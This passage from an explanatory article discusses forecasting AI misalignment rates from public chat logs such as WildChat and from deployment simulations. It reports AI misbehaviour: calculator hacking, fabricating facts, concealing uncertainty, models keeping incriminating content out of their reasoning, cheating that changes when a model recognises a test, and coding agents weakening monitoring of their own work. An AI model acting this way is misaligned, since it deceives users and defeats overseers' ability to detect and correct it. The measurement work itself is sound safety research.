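Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. For a behaviour with a real rate of 20 in 100,000, a 2.44-fold error means a forecast of about 49 or 8, and a 1.75-fold error means about 35 or 11. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a buyer who relied on them would choose the worse model more than a third of the time.

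These results are better than expected, given that WildChat is old and over-represents power users. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours, and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The behaviours differ in frequency by a factor of up to 10,000, so even forecasts this rough can separate common failures from rare ones.

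WildChat's openings also triggered a failure that could not have appeared in the log itself, because WildChat's chatbot had no browser to misuse. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often with these openings as it did on ChatGPT. Apparently, an old question that involved some arithmetic was enough to trigger it. An auditor can therefore use old prompts to find new behaviors, provided that people were already asking for the kind of task that triggers them.

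For six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with longer tasks and tools, such as promising to work in the background, they report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Yet they also give an average error of only 3.6-fold for the eight kinds of misalignment, which include all six of these. They must have averaged the errors in different ways, and a few very large errors probably explain the 37. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so not many resemble a long task.

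### Grading without the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply. OpenAI's graders could read it when looking for misalignment, but outsiders usually can't, and some types of misalignment are defined partly by what the reasoning contains. "Fabricated facts", for example, means presenting something as true after indicating in the reasoning that it isn't. A grader who sees only the reply can tell at most that the statement is false, which could be an honest mistake.

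When the researchers hid the reasoning, the average error for misalignment in the WildChat test rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115), but a test with so few behaviours could easily miss a real loss. In the five-model version, the error rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside auditor can probably manage without the reasoning for many behaviours, but shouldn't draw conclusions about what a model was hiding without seeing it.

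Access to the reasoning may become less useful to developers too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A grader that relies on this information could then detect less misbehaviour even if the new model misbehaves just as often.

### What 100,000 replies can rule out

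If none of the 100,000 new replies shows a behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 for its true rate, with 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches a fraction *s* of cases, the limit becomes about 3 / (*s* × 100,000), so it doubles to about 6 in 100,000 if the grader catches half. Near-copies in the log raise the limit further, because 1,000 versions of one template provide little more information about a model than a single version does. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the log.

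A published forecast can look more reassuring than this limit. The researchers add half a case to each count and one to the number of replies, so that no forecast is zero. For a behaviour that never appeared in 100,000 replies, the forecast is about 0.5 in 100,000, a sixth of the upper limit. It therefore helps to know how many observed cases a very low rate is based on.

Searching for unknown misbehaviour requires more data. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations, and they allowed for up to ten such types. Under these assumptions, they could be confident of finding a type only if its true rate was at least about 2.9 in 100,000. They found no new types. There is little evidence for the assumption about the audit, because the only new misbehaviour it is known to have caught is calculator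 hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

Simulations usually miss rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Oversampling risky openings and then giving them less weight in the estimate could help, but only if somebody can guess which openings are risky. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial testing for severe and unusual failures.

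### Why real openings look less like a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which would make the result a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers had GPT-5.2 complete several standard tests, then showed the full records to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the test runs as tests, depending on the test, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations.

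The signs that a conversation was a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the production conversations that the detector misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The detector would presumably make the same mistake on a log like LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many visitors came to compare models.

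This measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, but a model may not consider the question unless asked. So the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of production conversations and 62% to 76% of alignment test runs. The simulated conversations were again close to production. All these comparisons used private traffic. WildChat's openings might be easier to recognize because they are older and developers have trained models on them.

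Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning or restriction, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and wrong descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

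A small outside experiment found a larger effect from a single sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence hardly changed the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). Because the sentence hints at what the test measures, the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. Both findings suggest that real openings help largely because they give the model no purpose to guess at. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

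### Tools and other companies' models

Simulation is harder when a model uses tools. If a user asks an agent to delete old files, the new model can't be given access to the user's computer, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. The researchers had another model generate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. When a model had to pick the real run from a real and a simulated one, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

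A public chat log contains none of this material. A convincing imitation also doesn't show what an action would have done. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes a similar method for customer service agents at the digital bank Nubank, acknowledges this limit. The method invents responses for any tool that changes something, so it doesn't test the effects on the bank's real systems.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied existing agent sessions without simulating new ones. In 1.9% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public log of coding sessions, an agent severely weakened the monitoring or review of its work. The rate was 0.0% in sessions from Transluce, Zhang's own research group. The models and tasks both differed, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone, but it shows how poorly one group's sessions could predict another's. Researchers could start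 simulations from the openings of SWE-chat sessions if they can also reconstruct the code behind them.

It is also unclear whether WildChat predicts how other companies' models behave, since its users were talking to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios. The rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The two tests agree closely, but neither ranking was checked against production traffic, and newer models may simply do better on both. GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 could share the bias.

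As of early December 2026, no other company appears to have published a comparable check of WildChat against its own traffic. OpenAI still uses deployment simulation and lists it among its methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026). Its system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some outside scrutiny will come from a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which Transluce announced on 13 November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A direct replication would require another developer to forecast its own model's failures from WildChat and publish the real rates after release.
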